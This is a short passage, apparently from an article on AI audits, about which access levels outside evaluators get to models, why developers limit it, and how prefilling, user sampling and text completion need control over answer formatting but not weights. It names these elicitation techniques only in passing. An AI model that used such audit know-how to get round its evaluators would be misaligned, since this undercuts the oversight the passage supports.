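These levels are a proposal, and the code does not require them. Charnock and colleagues match black-box access to current best practice, which indicates how far ordinary audits are from the conditions in most of these experiments.

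Developers have reasons to limit access. Outsiders could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around a model's safeguards, and staff have to spend time supervising them. Secure computing systems could reduce the risk of leaks, but Charnock and colleagues think these systems need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

Some useful kinds of access would not require such systems. To use prefilling, user sampling or text completion, evaluators need to control where an answer begins or how the conversation is formatted, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. A developer could give them that control without showing them any weights or activations.
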